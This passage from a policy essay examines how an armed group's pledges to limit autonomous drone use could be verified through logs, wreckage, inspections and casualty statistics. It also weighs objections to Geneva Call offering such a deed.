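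Villagers can see where and when a drone struck, and the armed group cannot undo the damage before inspectors arrive. But the group can claim that a pilot flew the drone, and if that were true, the strike would not have breached the limits on autonomous use. Enforcing these limits therefore depends on reliable records of which drones had a pilot.

Requiring approval would hamper the group most where jamming is heavy, because a drone without a link cannot receive it. Steering the drone through an optical fibre would reduce this problem. Keeping records would also burden the group, and captured logs could reveal launch sites and pilots' names.

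People outside the control room can't see whether a person approved a target, but they can notice when a record is missing. If residents report a strike on the market road on 4 May and the group has no log of it, the group has broken its promise to keep records, whether a person or a machine chose the target. The group might write a log afterwards, so the deed should require it to send Geneva Call the hash of each log within a day. Record-keeping is therefore the easiest promise to enforce, though by itself it does the least for civilians.

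### Why software is harder to check than mines

Geneva Call's inspectors could count mines, and nuclear inspectors have been able to take measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment, developed for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, that distinguished missile types by the neutrons they emitted, with measurements that trained experts could check independently. The paper finds no comparable test that would reveal harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Researchers are trying to work out what neural networks have learned, but their methods do not yet produce results the whole field would accept.

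A more basic problem is that an inspector in the group's drone store cannot confirm that the autonomous software is gone. He can count the 40 drones with computers and perhaps examine the software on each. But *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) points out that the same drone can work with or without a pilot, and that its owner can upload changed software soon after an inspection. The Polisario Front's mines were gone once it blew them up, but this group could erase 40 copies of a program in front of witnesses and keep another on a memory card.

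Altmann had earlier worked on the problem with Mark Gubrud for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on military robots. Their working paper, ICRAC (2018), calls it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option, and they expect that governments would find the attempt far too intrusive. The paper proposes that states keep tamper-proof records of each engagement and release particular ones when a treaty organisation asks. The records would have to show that a person directly controlled the attack, not just that someone was watching and could have stopped it.

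States would have other checks as well. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann add routine inspections of the places where states make, store and use such systems, along with each state's own intelligence. They expect intelligence to reveal any violation large enough to be a serious strategic threat. An armed group's stock of forty drones would be far below that scale. Geneva Call also has no satellites, so it would have to rely on records, visits and whatever people told it.

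The deed could also pay more attention to hardware. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, notes that software spreads easily and is hard to monitor, so efforts to detect misuse of AI between states have focused on hardware. The group could hand over its 40 onboard computers for destruction, much as other groups have handed over mines. But it would lose the automatic tracking that helps its pilots hit targets they have already chosen, and it could buy replacements, since small computers have many civilian uses.

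A milder rule would require every armed drone to have a working radio or cable link. An inspector can look for an antenna, and the drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack had none. An antenna does not prove that a pilot was using it, but the rule would at least exclude drones that nobody could control after launch. I think the rule is well worth including because wreckage could reveal a breach long after the inspectors had left.

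A deed with these gaps would not be unusually weak for an arms control agreement. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. Its researchers also consider agreements without oversight fragile, so a deed should still include the checks that are possible.

### What investigators could learn after a strike

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, also favours checking after the event, using lessons from drone forensics (the examination of captured or crashed drones). In the invented case, investigators would have five main kinds of evidence.

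| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flight logs | Whether a pilot sent commands until impact | The group makes them and could falsify them from the start |
| Wreckage | An antenna, a processor, sometimes the list of targets | The explosion may destroy it, or the army may reach it first |
| Video | What the pilot could see before the attack | The group can withhold it, and a drone without a link sends none |
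| Residents | The place, the time and the victims | They cannot see who or what was steering |
| Former pilots and technicians | How the group really used its drones | They may have reasons to lie |

Each of these is weak by itself, but one can contradict another. Suppose the log shows a pilot steering by radio until the last second, but residents bring inspectors wreckage that never had an antenna. If the wreckage is from that drone, the log is false. A hash would not have revealed this, because it shows only that nobody changed the log after sending the hash.

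Wreckage is harder to use as evidence in a civil war than it was in Zaporizhzhia, where a government recovered the drones on its own territory. An army that recovers an armed group's drone controls the evidence and, as the group's enemy, has a strong incentive to find a breach. Geneva Call would need to have its own team examine the wreckage, as it did with the devices in Mindanao. Krähenmann and Dvaladze add that jamming armed drones can stop independent monitors from flying unarmed ones.

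Even good evidence may not produce an official finding. On 25 August 2026, seven weeks after the Zaporizhzhia strike, AP's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) added that there was no known case of a fully autonomous weapon being used against people. That may be consistent with the Zaporizhzhia strike, since the drone was probably targeting a propane tank rather than people, and the two organisations may not have investigated it. Still, if they have not confirmed a case in the world's most closely watched war, Geneva Call can expect to prove very few cases.

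Prosecutors might also want the records. The International Criminal Court's special protection for confidential information covers the ICRC but not Geneva Call, so a commander could fear that his own logs would be used to convict him. The deed could reduce that risk by having Geneva Call keep only the hashes and read the full logs on the group's premises, though a court might still ask the inspectors what they had read.

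### Why casualty figures would not reveal autonomy

Most armed groups carry out far too few strikes for an analyst to tell from casualty figures alone whether their drones are autonomous, even if autonomous drones make more mistakes.

Suppose that 10% of piloted strikes harm civilians and 15% of autonomous strikes do. Both rates are invented for illustration. The analyst accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Statisticians call these the 5% significance level and 80% power. The number of strikes he needs of each kind, *n*, is:

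*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 685

In the formula, 0.125 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power.

The analyst therefore needs about 685 piloted strikes and 685 autonomous ones, or 1,370 in all. The hypothetical group has only 200 drones, and ACLED recorded just 187 drone attacks by JNIM in more than three years. A larger difference would take fewer strikes to detect. If 30% of autonomous strikes harmed civilians, about 62 of each kind would be enough, but roughly 19 of the autonomous strikes would have harmed civilians by then.

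The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows which strikes were autonomous, which is what he is trying to find out. Without that knowledge, he can only compare the group's overall rate before and after a suspected change. If one strike in five became autonomous, the overall rate would rise from 10% to 11%, and he would need nearly 15,000 strikes from each period to detect the increase.

A difference in civilian casualties between autonomous and piloted drones would not prove much either. The group might send autonomous drones mainly to empty roads, which would make them look safer than piloted ones, or mainly to towns with heavy jamming, which would make them look worse. An autonomous drone that attacked only soldiers would also break the pledge on targeting people without harming any civilians. Geneva Call should still count civilian casualties, because reducing them is the purpose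 of the deed, but it cannot use the count to determine whether the group kept its pledges on autonomy.

### Objections to offering such a deed

One objection is that advice on using drones lawfully can also help an armed group destroy more targets. For example, the Ukrainian guidelines, which Geneva Call co-wrote, advise crews to protect autonomous drones against hacking and to confirm before launch that they are protected against electronic warfare. The guidelines also advise crews to analyse what went differently from the plan after a mission and update their tactics.

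Geneva Call has faced a similar difficulty with bombs. In 2025 it worked with Barisan Revolusi Nasional, a separatist group in southern Thailand, on measures that included "safer use of explosive devices". There were 141 bombings in the region that year. The group later reported telling its members to limit their use of victim-activated devices, which would spare civilians if they obeyed. But learning to use explosives more safely may also make the members more capable bombers.

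The best reply to this objection is to separate advice about when not to attack from advice about how to succeed. Telling a pilot to wait until a lorry leaves the market can only delay or prevent a strike. Some advice both protects civilians and helps the group fight. Protection against hacking, for example, stops an outsider from turning a drone on a village but also keeps it flying towards the army. Geneva Call should generally not give armed groups such technical help, even if some drones remain less reliable as a result. Counter-terrorism law is another reason for caution. The objection is weaker against the deed itself, which mostly limits what the group may do, though a group that reviews its own logs will also learn from its misses.

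Governments may also object that signing makes rebels look respectable. The mine deed has a clause saying that it does not affect a group's legal status. In South Sudan, Geneva Call feared that its work would seem to give armed groups political legitimacy, so it kept 125 government officials informed and spoke only about the humanitarian consequences of the war and the parties' legal duties.

That may not be enough for autonomous weapons. A group that signs the mine deed gives up the weapon altogether, but the invented group would return from Geneva with a document describing where it may use autonomous drones, which it could easily present as permission. The deed should therefore state that it authorises no attack. Geneva Call might do better to offer only the pledge on people at first, and add the limits on place and time once states have agreed on their own rules.

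Commanders will have a different complaint, that AI may be their best means of fighting a stronger army. Krähenmann and Dvaladze observed that converted civilian drones give armed groups some of the air power they normally lack, and autonomy could preserve that power when the army starts jamming the drones' signals. The preamble to Geneva Call's mine deed refers to the "limited military utility" of mines, but nobody could honestly say the same of autonomous drones. The states that left the Mine Ban Treaty reasoned much as these commanders would.

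Under the pledges, the group could still keep its piloted drones, add fibre-optic ones, and use automatic attacks against armoured vehicles in empty areas. A matching declaration by the government would make the pledges more attractive, because neither side's soldiers would then face drones that automatically target people. I expect this would persuade more commanders than a legal argument, but a government that refuses all dealings with rebels is unlikely to agree to it.

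The hardest objection is that the groups most likely to misuse autonomous drones will not sign. Geneva Call's three declarations from the Sahel in 2025 came from its work with self-defence groups, not with JNIM. By January 2019 Geneva Call had engaged more than 120 armed groups and de facto authorities. Just over 60 had signed at least one deed, so roughly half had signed none.

A deed could protect people within range of a signatory's drones, but not people threatened by a group that rejects it. It might work best with groups that have ordinary drones but no autonomous software yet, because they would not have to give up anything they rely on. A sceptic could fairly object that such groups promise very little by signing. The promise would begin to restrict them when a sponsor or volunteer offered them the software, and by then their fighters should already have orders not to use it.
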